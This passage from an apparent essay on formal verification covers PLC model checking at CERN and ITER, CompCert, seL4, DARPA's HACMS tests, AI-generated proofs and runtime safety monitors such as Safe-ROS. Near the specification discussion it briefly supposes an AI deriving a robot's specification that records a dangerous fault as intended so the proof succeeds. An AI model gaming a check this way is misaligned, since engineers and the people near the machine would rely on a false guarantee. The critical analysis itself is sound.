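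The second of these is more serious, because a key released under the wrong conditions could let somebody into the tunnel when it is unsafe. Model checking found the error in a program that the access-control experts were also testing in the laboratory. Some other modules had too many settings and inputs for the tool to handle.

The printed formula for the successful check has a problem of its own. Simplified further, part of it compares two groups of doors:

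closed doors that are installed and in the chain = doors that are installed or in the chain

The "or" in the printed formula should be an "and". In the paper's own example, doors 1 and 4 are installed and closed, but only door 1 belongs to the chain. The left side of the formula contains door 1 and the right side contains doors 1 and 4, so the formula is false in a situation that Fernández and colleagues describe as safe. PLCverif reported the requirement as satisfied, so it must have received a different formula. The paper labels the printed one as simplified, and there is no reason to doubt the result, but a reader would need the files to know exactly what the tool proved.

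### Commands that switch off a protection

An operator sometimes has to send a command that makes a machine less safe. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, has a control system that protects it against failures and mistakes. During maintenance or commissioning, engineers may need to disable one of the system's protections or force a signal to a fixed value, and they do this remotely from a computer screen. A garbled or misdirected message must not disable a protection or force a signal.

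ITER's developers therefore designed a procedure called High Integrity Operator Commands, which Fernández, Darvas and colleagues, in *Applying Model Checking to Critical PLC Applications*, described in 2017. It assumes nothing about the reliability of the network between the screen and the PLC. To override one signal, the two sides exchange six messages:

1. The screen's software sends the PLC's identification number, a mark for step 1 and the first of three codes for this override. The PLC sends back an acknowledgement with the same code.
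2. The software sends the mark for step 2 and the second code, and the PLC acknowledges them.
3. The software sends the mark for step 3 and the third code. The PLC reports success and overrides the signal.

The operator compares the codes on the screen with a written procedure. The PLC discards any message with another controller's number. If the step or the code is wrong, the PLC aborts the exchange and informs the operator's side. The exchange must finish within a set time. Unlike the delivery robot with its blank cell, the design specifies a response to each kind of wrong message.

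The program that carries this out has about 1,500 lines and more than 150 variables. Fernández and colleagues first checked whether the PLC always answers a correct first message with the correct acknowledgement. After they simplified the program, for example by reducing the size of its integers, the tool showed within 29 seconds that the PLC does not. Some of the reasons were harmless, such as a message meant for another PLC, an active fault signal, or a procedure that somebody had disabled. The team added these exceptions to the requirement one by one, but the tool still found a sequence in which the acknowledgement did not arrive. ITER's experts had not yet explained this sequence when the paper appeared.

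Other counterexamples were more worrying. In some, the PLC overrode a critical signal even though messages had arrived out of order or overlapped. In others, the operator's side sent an abort request, in effect a stop command, but the PLC carried out the override anyway.

Fernández and colleagues did not claim that these were all bugs. The requirements might have been incomplete, or the model inaccurate. The model could be inaccurate because the program used Siemens blocks that the team had to rewrite from documentation, simplifying some of them. The team also left out the operator's software, which has its own checks and might never send such sequences. But the procedure is supposed to work even when the network delivers the wrong messages, so this is a weak defence of the program. The verification was still in progress in 2017, though the team had already found and fixed discrepancies in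 earlier versions of the program.

The team also deliberately used false requirements. They asked the tool to prove that nobody can ever override a given signal, and it produced a counterexample showing a successful override step by step. This confirmed that overrides could occur in the model, so the other requirements, which concerned overrides, were not vacuous for lack of one.

### Proofs about blocks with secret code

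The rewritten Siemens blocks at ITER reflected a wider difficulty. A proof about a whole program requires knowing exactly what every block in it does, but PLC manufacturers supply many ready-made blocks without revealing their code, including `ESTOP1`, Siemens's emergency-stop block.

CERN met this problem again when it verified the access system of FAIR, an accelerator facility at the GSI research centre in Germany. Like CERN's own access system, it keeps people away from the beam. GSI wrote the requirements, one CERN team wrote the program and another verified it. In *Working Together for Safer Systems* (2023), Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues sort the discrepancies such a project can find into three classes. The program may do what the safety engineers wanted but differ from the specification, the program may have a bug, or the specification may contain a slip such as a wrong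 variable name. They write that most bugs in the program come from changed priorities, meaning which condition takes precedence when two apply at once.

Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service*, explain how they dealt with the secret blocks. Their example is a simplified form of `FDBACK`, a block that engineers can use to check that a contactor has really opened. In this version, the block expects its `ON` input to be false and its `FEEDBACK` input to be true. If that is not so for two cycles, it reports an error, which lasts until someone acknowledges it. The team worked in steps:

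1. They read the manufacturer's documentation and ran the real block in a simulator.
2. They changed the inputs by hand to produce every behaviour in the documentation, and recorded the outputs cycle by cycle.
3. A program turned each recording into assertions, such as "in cycle 1 there is no error".
4. They wrote their own version of the block in ordinary PLC code.
5. PLCverif checked that their version satisfied all the assertions. If it did not, they corrected it and repeated the process.

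The real `FDBACK` took about 100 lines. The team also modelled `ESTOP1` and the counter `CTUD`, among others, and added them to PLCverif for later projects to use. In the end, the access program met all its formal requirements. As far as the team knew, no organisation had previously asked another to verify a complete, real safety-critical PLC program.

The result depends on how well the team's versions match the original blocks, whose code is secret. PLCverif proved that each version behaves like the original in the sequences that somebody had simulated, which only amounts to a test of the original. For example, if nobody simulated pressing the acknowledgement button in the same cycle in which the error appears, the original might clear the error while the team's version keeps it. A proof that relied on that version would then be wrong about the machine. Such coincidences are easy to leave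 out of a simulation, just as the drawing of `PULSE` left one out. Only the manufacturer, who has the code, could prove that the versions match.

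## Proofs that reach the machine code, and the faults found outside them, 2009 to 2026

CERN's engineers had to verify their access system without seeing the code of the Siemens blocks inside it. Even a programmer who writes every line of a stop routine depends on a compiler, an operating system and a processor that other people built. At Darlington, the regulator trusted the compiler because of its record in service. By 2009, researchers had proofs for CompCert, a C compiler, and seL4, the core of an operating system.

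### A compiler with a proof

Xavier Leroy, of the French institute INRIA, wrote CompCert in Coq, a theorem prover that is also a programming language. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, calls its main theorem semantic preservation. Simplified, it states:

if CompCert turns source program S into assembly code A, and S has no undefined behaviour, then A does only what S allows

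Here, what a program "does" means its observable behavior, such as the values it writes to a motor's control register. So if somebody has proved that a stop routine's source code switches the motor output off, the assembly code does so too.

The condition about undefined behaviour matters because the C standard gives no meaning to programs that make certain mistakes. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, count 191 kinds. In one of their examples, programmers tidying up some code accidentally made it shift a 32-bit number by 32 places. The standard doesn't define the result, so any compiler output was allowed, and the compiler removed a safety check. A proof about the compiler cannot prevent this, so somebody also has to show that the source code is free of such mistakes.

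The proof also ends at the assembly code. AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert* explains that an ordinary assembler and linker turn this code into the file that runs, though a separate tool can check that file afterwards. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) identify other places where an error could get in, including the formal descriptions of C and of the processor, and the way CompCert calls algorithms that the proof doesn't cover.

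### A kernel that keeps programs apart

Suppose the delivery robot runs its stop routine and its camera software on the same computer. The proof about the stop routine assumes that only the routine changes the variable `running`. If the camera software has a bug that makes it write past the end of its own memory, it could set `running` back to true or overwrite the routine itself. The proof would still be correct, but its conclusion might not hold for the robot because its assumption would be false.

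One solution is a separate computer, like the safety controller in a factory robot. Another is to have the operating system isolate the programs from each other. That is the job of its kernel, the part that controls memory and the processor.

The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of C. A program on seL4 can reach a piece of memory, a device or another program only if it holds a capability, which is a record, kept by the kernel, of an object and what the holder may do with it. The seL4 project lists what its proofs establish, though not every version of the kernel has all of them:

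- The C code behaves exactly as the kernel's specification describes.
- The machine code behaves as the C code does. Instead of using a proved compiler, the team has a tool that checks the output of an ordinary one.
- A program cannot change another program's data, read it or interfere with its access to resources without authorisation.

If the camera software has no capability for the stop routine's memory or for the motor output, it cannot tamper with either, however many bugs it has, so nobody has to verify it. The designer must still give the stop routine enough processor time, because intact memory is no use if the routine runs too late. For this purpose, researchers have calculated upper limits on how long the kernel's own operations take.

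seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the conditions:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct.
- The hardware works as the model describes, and the kernel manages its caches properly.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- No device misuses direct memory access, which lets hardware write to memory without going through the processor.
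- The team has correctly listed the conditions under which the kernel's own use of memory is safe. The prover does not check that this list is complete.
- For secrecy only, no information leaks through channels missing from the model, such as timing. The team knows that some does.

The condition on direct memory access is the most likely to cause trouble in the robot, because cameras often deliver images this way. A faulty camera driver could make the camera overwrite the stop routine, even though the camera software has no capability for that memory. The designer has to verify the driver or put a verified component in front of it.

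According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since the proof was completed in 2009. In the same period, small defects were found in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code. The project is reporting on its own product, but it would have little reason to invent the defects.

### Attacking a drone and a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested these ideas on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). The programme began with an attack, which its managers, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, describe in *The HACMS program* (2017). Professional hackers had six weeks with each vehicle and access to its documents and source code. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, set it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. They also broke into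 the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter big enough for two pilots. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked.

The researchers first rebuilt the quadcopter. They gave it a slightly faster processor and rewrote much of its software, including the flight control and the radio link, in Ivory, a language designed to rule out memory errors. They proved three properties of the result:

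1. The software never reads or writes memory that it should not.
2. It drops every message that is malformed or not authenticated.
3. The motor controller eventually acts on every authenticated, well-formed message that reaches the quadcopter.

The third is a liveness property, and it rules out the delivery robot's fault, in which a valid stop command disappears without effect. But it sets no deadline, and Fisher and colleagues point out that it does not help if jamming keeps the message from arriving. The hackers had another six weeks with the full source code and could not break in.

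In the second phase both aircraft had two computers, one to fly and one to communicate with the ground and run the camera. The second computer ran seL4 with two compartments, one for the security-critical code and one for Linux with unverified camera software. This time the hackers also received administrator rights inside the Linux compartment, as if an attack on it had already succeeded. They destroyed the quadcopter's camera software in mid-flight but could not escape the compartment or disturb the flight.

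In February 2017 the Little Bird flew a course in Arizona while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked it. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the safety pilot on board never had to touch the controls.

This is strong evidence that isolation works, though a failed attack does not prove it. The rules excluded physical attacks and jamming, and DARPA assumed the hardware was correct. Most of the flight software was not proved to fly the aircraft properly, since Ivory prevents memory errors but not wrong calculations. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the argument from the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole aircraft was informal.

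### Where the remaining faults were

Yang and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the output from one compiler's version differed from the rest, that compiler probably had a bug. They reported more than 325 bugs in eleven compilers, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without a warning.

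CompCert was one of them. It mistranslated this line:

`return -1 <= (1 && x);`

The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, and −1 is less than both, so the function should always return 1 (true). CompCert's version returned 0. This bug and five like it were in the front end, the first stage of the compiler, which the proof did not yet cover. Two more came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which lacked a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction that does not exist, though the assembler rejected it. Csmith also made CompCert crash a handful of times, but these crashes did not produce wrong code. In about six years of processor time, Yang and colleagues found no errors in CompCert's proved middle stages, although all the other compilers had errors in their middle stages.

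In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They found 16 faults, 11 of them in the shim layer, the code that connects the proved program to the operating system and the network. One server crashed because its programmers assumed that a request always arrives in one piece.

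Another fault counted as part of the shim layer is harder to classify. A server crashed when it tried to help a computer that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function that failed had been generated from proved code, but it used up its available memory, which the proof did not consider. This case matters for verifying stop routines, because a routine that always computes the right answer can still crash before it gives one.

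Three faults were in the verification tools. The worst was in a build tool that reported success if the prover crashed, even for a program that contained a false statement. The tool stopped reading the output at a line that suggested success, so it missed the error message that followed.

The last two faults were in specifications. One was a check that could never fail, like the vacuous formulas for factory controllers. The other was a specification that did not require the system to carry out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the code that detects duplicates, and the program still passed verification. Its developers replied that they had never meant to guarantee that requests would not be repeated. But a robot that is told once to back up a metre and does it twice may hit someone.

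In more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the proved protocols, the rules the computers use to agree. Four widely used systems without proofs had 12 reported protocol bugs in one year.

The closest recent study, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), concerns cryptography. It describes thirteen vulnerabilities in two libraries that their maker had advertised as verified. One vulnerability caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Nine of the thirteen were in unverified code, and four, including a wrong constant, were in the specifications and proofs.

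| Study | Specification, model or proof | Verification tool | Unverified code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert (Yang and colleagues), without crashes | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Three distributed systems (Fonseca and colleagues) | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Cryptographic libraries (Kobeissi) | 4 | 0 | 9 |

Cryspen, which Kobeissi calls CE Labs, makes the libraries. In February 2026, when Kobeissi had published only five of the vulnerabilities, the company replied that nobody had found bugs in the verified code. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, disputes this in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026). The two companies disagree partly about whether a wrong specification counts as a bug in verified code. For users it should, since code that faithfully follows a wrong constant gives wrong results. Cryspen says in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that an older verified library, HACL*, has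 had several bugs in nine years of use.

### The falling price of a proof

Unverified code accounts for 26 of the 37 faults in the table. The obvious remedy is to verify more of it, but until recently that took too much work. Fisher and colleagues report that designing and writing seL4 took two person-years and verifying it took eleven, plus nine more to improve the proof tools. The proof is about 480,000 lines long, or 48 lines for every line of the kernel.

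AI has quickly changed how proofs are written. *We have proof automation now* (ImperialViolet, 2026) describes writing a decompressor in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. The decompressor builds a table of states for decoding symbols, and it works only if, for each symbol, exactly one state leads to any given next state. Several language models proved this and three related properties in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, though they had to change the code to make it easier to prove.

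AI agents have also written and proved a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library. Its main theorem, slightly shortened, is

decompress(compress(data)) = data

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 test in which another AI agent attacked the program with 105 million malformed or random inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the Lean code. It found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that every Lean program needs, and a crash in the part that reads archive files, which had no proofs. Both faults were outside the proofs, like those found in CompCert fifteen years earlier.

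Larger systems are harder for AI provers. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) used a theorem from seL4 to show why language models still struggled with such proofs. By July, *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) had estimated that proving the whole kernel's 70,000 to 140,000 goals would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million, at an average of $12.60 per problem. The estimate extrapolates from benchmark problems, and nobody has yet redone the seL4 proof this way. However, AI provers are already being applied to code in commercial use. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) describe how they translated cryptographic code into Lean and had two AI systems complete the proofs.

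Recent work in mathematics shows how little the length of a proof now limits formal verification. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of Lean. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day, after several independent checks, the communities of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

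No person can read 17 million lines, so people must rely on the program that checks them. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a bug that made Lean display a short, invalid proof of Fermat's theorem as checked. Lean's developers have fixed the bug. The Darlington engineers repeated their proofs by hand because they had no qualified prover. Lean's users can recheck a proof with less work, using the independently written programs listed in Lean (2026).

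### Is the hard part now stating the right property?

Mathematicians agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis without having a proof, but nobody has an equally settled statement of what a delivery robot should do when a sleeve catches on its platform.

Even the zlib theorem guarantees less than it seems to, because a program that "compresses" and "decompresses" a file by just copying it also satisfies the equation. Other theorems about the compression format, and zlib's own tests, rule this out for the Lean version, but someone had to realise that the equation was not enough.

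David Parnas had complained at Darlington that the documents were too imprecise to check the code against. Making proofs easier to produce does not solve that problem. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) makes a similar case about security. If the designers trust the wrong component and write that trust into the specification, a misplaced boundary "will be faithfully proved correct". The paper also warns that a team with a failed proof and a release date may weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. Someone could relax a robot's stopping limit from half a second to a whole second, for example, and the change would look like ordinary engineering judgement. The paper therefore recommends reviewing changes to specifications as strictly as changes to code.

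The table only partly supports these critics, since most of the faults were in code without a proof and only eight were in specifications, models or proofs. Proofs that take little effort should reduce the faults in unproved code. But proving the shim layer first requires specifying exactly how the network and the operating system behave, and many of the layer's faults came from wrong beliefs about that behavior.

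AI can also do some of this work. *Specula* (2026) describes a tool that reads a program, writes a formal model and the properties it should satisfy, and runs a model checker. The tool found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 200 of them through model checking. The researchers had reported 89 of the bugs to developers, who had confirmed 68. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) also starts from existing code, in this case for processing payments. The model checker predicted that an order for $21.80 could be marked as paid after a charge of $16.80, and running the real code confirmed it.

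These impressive results show that a useful specification need not start with an expert writing from scratch. But the underpaid order is a fault only because people expect "paid" to mean paid in full. That expectation is common enough for a language model to have learned it, but expectations about a particular machine and its surroundings may not be written down anywhere.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote the specifications, code and proofs for programs that check the answers of automatic solvers. It concludes that once the code and proofs are machine-checked, "the specifications carry the weight". Human and independent reviewers found defects in the specifications and in the published standards on which some of them were based. The agents' own tests had missed some of these defects.

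An AI system that derived a specification from the delivery robot's program would find that a stop command during a lift has no effect. It could record this as the intended behaviour, and the proof would then succeed. Or it could notice that stop works in every other state and ask whether the exception is deliberate, as Heimdahl and Leveson's criterion would have required. Someone who knows the platform, its brake and its load would still have to decide what the robot should do instead.

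## A verified monitor around a controller nobody can verify, 1996 to 2026

Some controllers can't be fully verified because nobody can write a complete specification for them. For a neural network that steers a drone by camera, the specification would have to give the right command for every possible image. Other controllers, such as commercial autopilots, may come without their source code. Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, but an older approach leaves the controller unproved and adds a small verified program called a runtime monitor. The monitor checks the machine as it runs and switches to a simpler controller when the machine nears a limit.

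Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the usual name for this arrangement, the Simplex architecture, to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues. In 2001 Sha described it in an aerospace setting as using "simplicity to control complexity". It has three parts:

- The main controller does the job well, but nobody has shown that it is safe.
- The backup controller is simple enough to verify. It may do nothing except brake.
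- The monitor chooses, many times a second, which of the two controls the motors.

### When the monitor has to switch

A robot moving at full speed 1 centimetre from a wall has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer brake in time. So the monitor has to act well before the machine breaks a safety limit.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines two sets of states, where a state is a list of values such as position and speed. A state is admissible if it meets every safety limit. The recoverable states, R, are admissible states from which the backup controller can keep the machine in R from then on. A robot about to hit a wall is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one.

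Suppose the machine is in state x and the monitor will check it again after Δ seconds. Let Reach(x, Δ) contain every state the machine could enter before that check, whatever the main controller does. The monitor leaves the main controller in charge only if

Reach(x, Δ) ⊆ R

The symbol ⊆ means the first set lies entirely inside the second. Safety then follows by induction. The machine starts in R. If the condition holds, the machine is still in R at the next check. If the condition fails, the backup controller takes over while the machine is in R and keeps it there. The proof does not use the main controller's code, so the main controller could be a neural network or even a random-number generator.

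The proof relies on the monitor and the backup controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the machine is safe only if both execute correctly, and that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller. If all three share a computer and the main controller crashes it, no protection is left, so they need separate computers or a kernel like seL4.

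### How far a machine travels before it stops

For a robot driving towards a wall, the condition reduces to a formula for stopping distance. Suppose the robot moves at speed v and its brakes reduce that speed at a constant rate a. Braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the robot travels v²/(2a) before it stops.

The brakes don't act at once. The monitor has to wait for the next sensor reading, process it and send a command, and the motors need time to respond. If all this takes t seconds, the robot first covers another vt. The total is

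stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a)

or speed times delay, plus speed squared over twice the braking rate. The monitor must switch while the wall is still at least this far away.

The formula assumes that the robot does not speed up during the delay. The braking rule for the Paris metro, R(v), is the same calculation without that assumption.

Doubling a robot's speed doubles the distance it travels before braking and quadruples its braking distance, so a fixed trigger distance is adequate only up to a certain speed. Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025) used a constant stopping zone in *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* to keep their model simple, although they note that the right value depends on speed, inertia and braking distance. They were more careful about stale data, requiring every action to last more than twice as long as the interval between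 scans, because a moving robot soon leaves the place where it made its last scan.

### Finding the recoverable states

For the robot and the wall, R contains every combination of distance and speed at which the brakes can still stop the robot in time. Most machines have more than these two variables. If the backup controller only multiplies the measured state by fixed numbers, R can be an ellipsoid, the set of states x for which xᵀPx < 1, where P is a table of constants. A monitor can check this with a few multiplications.

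The monitor must also account for how far the state could move before the next check. A common method is to shrink R by a margin, equal to the fastest rate at which the state can change times the interval between checks, and to switch once the machine leaves the smaller set. This takes almost no computing power but can make the monitor switch earlier than necessary. If a robot's top speed is 1 metre per second and the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, the margin is 10 centimetres, even when the robot is moving at a tenth of that speed.

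*SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, expresses the margin as a time. Its monitor switches if the machine could leave the safe region in less than two monitoring periods. One period would be too short, because a machine that could leave in slightly more than one period would pass the check and have almost no time left at the next check.

A monitor can interrupt less often if it calculates the reachable states while the machine runs, using the command the main controller has just proposed. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applies this to autonomous vehicles. If the states the vehicle could soon reach overlap an obstacle or the predicted path of another vehicle, a controller designed to avoid collisions takes over. The prediction assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed and direction. This avoids many needless interventions, but the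 guarantee does not cover a driver who swerves.

Some designs do not need a verified backup controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre in advance and check the result. The machine keeps the latest manoeuvre that passed and can fall back on it at any time.

None of these methods has displaced the others. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (October 2026) still described a choice between quick checks, which become overcautious when the known recoverable region is small, and calculations that may be too slow for a small onboard computer.

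### A standard for aircraft

Aviation regulators normally want evidence of how a manufacturer developed each piece of software on an aircraft, but nobody can supply it for many neural networks or off-the-shelf parts. In 2013 researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory proposed the Simplex idea for such cases under the name run-time assurance. ASTM, a standards organisation, turned it into a standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017). The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is the active one.

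Under this standard, the main controller may lack the usual evidence, but the monitor, the switch and the backup controller must have it. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the second edition, these parts must meet the level of assurance that the main controller's job would otherwise require.

The standard sets two boundaries. If the aircraft crosses the outer one, the safety system has failed. The monitor switches control at the inner one, and the space between them has to be wide enough for the recovery. The designer must therefore quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery manoeuvre. The designer must also ensure that the switch does not jolt the aircraft and that the monitor can return control to the main controller.

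A monitor is no use where it cannot detect the danger, and a recovery manoeuvre is no use where it does not work. The standard calls the remaining conditions the system's coverage:

coverage = (D_R1 ∪ D_R2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

Each D_R is the set of operating conditions in which one recovery manoeuvre works, and each D_M is the set in which one monitor works. ∪ combines sets, and ∩ keeps only the conditions that both sets share. Suppose a drone has one monitor, which needs a terrain map, and one recovery manoeuvre, a steep climb that works only below 3,000 metres. The drone may fly only below 3,000 metres and over mapped ground.

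The standard's main example, which predates the current interest in neural networks, is an automatic system that keeps US Air Force F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. The unverified main controller is the pilot, who has a licence but may be disoriented or unconscious. When a crash is imminent, an autopilot takes over, performs a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

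By 2020 Collins Aerospace was presenting the same architecture for learned controllers. Its slides, *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), state that such a component "may still contain surprises", so the architecture relies on the monitor to keep them from affecting safety.

### Safe-ROS: an inspection robot with a verified monitor

Roboticists have adopted monitors more slowly than model checking. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 181 papers published from 2007 to 2024. Model checking appeared in 130 of them and runtime verification in 24, though the number with runtime verification has grown substantially since 2013.

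In *Safe-ROS* (2025), Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis at the University of Manchester model-checked a monitor and then ran it on a robot. The robot, a four-wheeled Scout Mini, is intended to inspect nuclear stores. Its software uses ROS, the Robot Operating System, a popular framework for connecting the parts of a robot. Ordinary, unverified ROS packages estimate its position and plan its path. The safety requirement is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres.

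A stop takes five steps:

1. A lidar, or laser scanner, measures the distances to surrounding objects.
2. A Java program finds the shortest distance. If it is below 0.05 metres, the program adds `too_close` to the beliefs of a software agent. A belief here is just an entry in the agent's memory.
3. The agent has a single plan, which runs when `too_close` appears. It carries out the action `stop_moving` and then adds the belief `stopped`.
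4. `stop_moving` sends the value "true" to a relay, a Python program between the path planner and the motors.
5. The relay normally forwards the planner's velocity commands. After receiving "true", it sends zero velocity instead.

### What the two proofs cover

Benjumea and colleagues used a model checker to prove this property of the agent:

□(too_close → ◇ stopped)

Whenever (□) the agent believes that it is too close, it eventually (◇) believes that it has stopped. The word in the requirement was "immediately", but the team could not express deadlines in the model checker, so they settled for "eventually".

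A more serious weakness is that the agent adds the belief `stopped` itself as soon as it has issued the command, and no sensor confirms that the robot is standing still. If someone deleted `stop_moving` from this plan, the agent would go straight from `too_close` to `stopped`, and the property would still hold. The proof therefore does not depend on the robot stopping, or even on the agent sending the command.

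The property could also be vacuous, true only because its condition, `too_close`, never occurs. During model checking, a small test program supplies the agent's beliefs in place of the lidar. The excerpt in the paper supplies `stopped` at random but never `too_close`, though the complete program may well supply it.

The second proof concerns the relay. The team rewrote its logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, which automatically proved that

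- the relay starts with no stop requested;
- each message from the agent sets the stop request to the value in the message;
- while a stop is requested, the relay answers every velocity command with zero, and otherwise it forwards the command unchanged.

This is the more useful result, because it concerns what the relay sends towards the motors. But it applies to a 25-line model and not to the Python program on the robot. The complete chain has this support:

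| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The lidar detects the obstacle | tests |
| The Java program adds `too_close` | tests |
| The agent adds `stopped` | proof, without a deadline |
| The agent's message reaches the relay | tests |
| The relay sends zero velocity | proof about a model of the relay |
| The robot stops before it hits something | tests |

### What silence means to the relay

The paper gives two incompatible descriptions of how a stop ends. In the text, the robot moves again once stop signals cease, but in the Dafny model it moves again only when the relay receives an explicit "false". The printed Java code never sends "false", so a robot running it would stay stopped until something else reset the relay.

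The version in the text is riskier. The agent's plan runs when `too_close` first appears, so the agent might send only one signal for each obstacle. The relay would then receive no further signals while the obstacle was still there, and if it let the robot move whenever no signal was arriving, the robot could drive into the obstacle.

In both versions the relay forwards commands until it first receives "true". If the agent crashes or loses its connection to the relay, the robot drives on without protection. In a factory emergency stop, by contrast, a broken wire stops the machine. The relay could work the same way, forwarding commands only while "all clear" messages keep arriving and stopping the robot if one is late.

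Another gap in the model is that a stop request only changes a stored value. The relay sends a zero velocity only when the planner issues its next velocity command. If the planner crashes while the robot is moving, that command never comes, and whether the robot stops depends on what its motor controller does when commands cease. The Python program may handle this better than the model, but the proof cannot show that it does.

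### Is 5 centimetres enough?

Benjumea and colleagues do not give the robot's speed, its braking rate or the delay before it brakes, so readers cannot calculate its stopping distance from the paper. The following distances illustrate what a 5-centimetre limit would require. They come from the formula and assume that the robot slows by 2 metres per second every second.

| Speed | Stopping distance, 0.1 s delay | Stopping distance, 0.3 s delay |
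|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 3 cm | 7 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 11 cm | 21 cm |
| 1 m/s | 35 cm | 55 cm |

With a delay of 0.1 seconds, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second covers the whole 5 centimetres before the brakes act, so it hits the obstacle at full speed. For a trigger distance D, the highest safe speed is

v = a(√(t² + 2D/a) − t)

which gives about 0.29 metres per second for a delay of 0.1 seconds and 0.15 for a delay of 0.3.

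The lidar also measures distances from itself, not from the edge of the robot, and the printed code compares the shortest distance directly with 0.05 metres. Unless another part of the program corrects for this, a scanner mounted 20 centimetres behind the front bumper would not trigger a stop before the bumper hit the wall.

In simulation, the robot visited three inspection points and returned, and the monitor stopped it when it came too close to a wall or an object. In the laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit, but the paper does not report how many trials there were or how far from the obstacles it stopped. The result also does not cover obstacles that the lidar missed.

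Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They call the work a proof of concept and write that their guarantees mainly cover the agent's internal decisions, not errors in perception, late messages or the behaviour of the motors. The monitor and the planner share a computer and a lidar, but Benjumea and colleagues would give each its own in a finished system. They add that a simple hardware cut-off could do what the monitor does now. They use an agent because later versions could do more than stop the robot, such as drive it back to the door.

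### An emergency mode with no way out

Abeywickrama, Fisher and Dennis, also at Manchester, worked with Frederic Wheeler of the engineering company Amentum on a monitor with more than one response. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, model a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. The robot exists only as a model, written in RoboChart, a language for describing robots as state machines. Its monitor has three modes:

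| Mode | Radiation | Speed | Operator's heading and speed commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | normal | full | accepted |
| Caution | above the first limit | reduced | ignored |
| Emergency retrieval | above the second limit | zero | ignored |

Once the robot enters emergency retrieval, it cannot leave that mode. It stands still until someone fetches it. The model checker explored 209 states and confirmed that the monitor never deadlocks, which means that its software can always take a further step, even when the robot is standing still.

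Another check compares the possible sequences of events with a specification that allows only a zero-speed command after every critical radiation reading. By itself, this check rules out a wrong command but not a missing one, because a monitor that did nothing after the reading would produce no forbidden sequence. The deadlock check rules out a missing command by showing that the monitor cannot get stuck before sending the only command allowed.

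Abeywickrama and colleagues also modelled the robot in PRISM, a model checker that handles probabilities. Here one formula does not match its description. The description promises that critical radiation always triggers the emergency mode, but the formula is

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 2 & sw = 2)]

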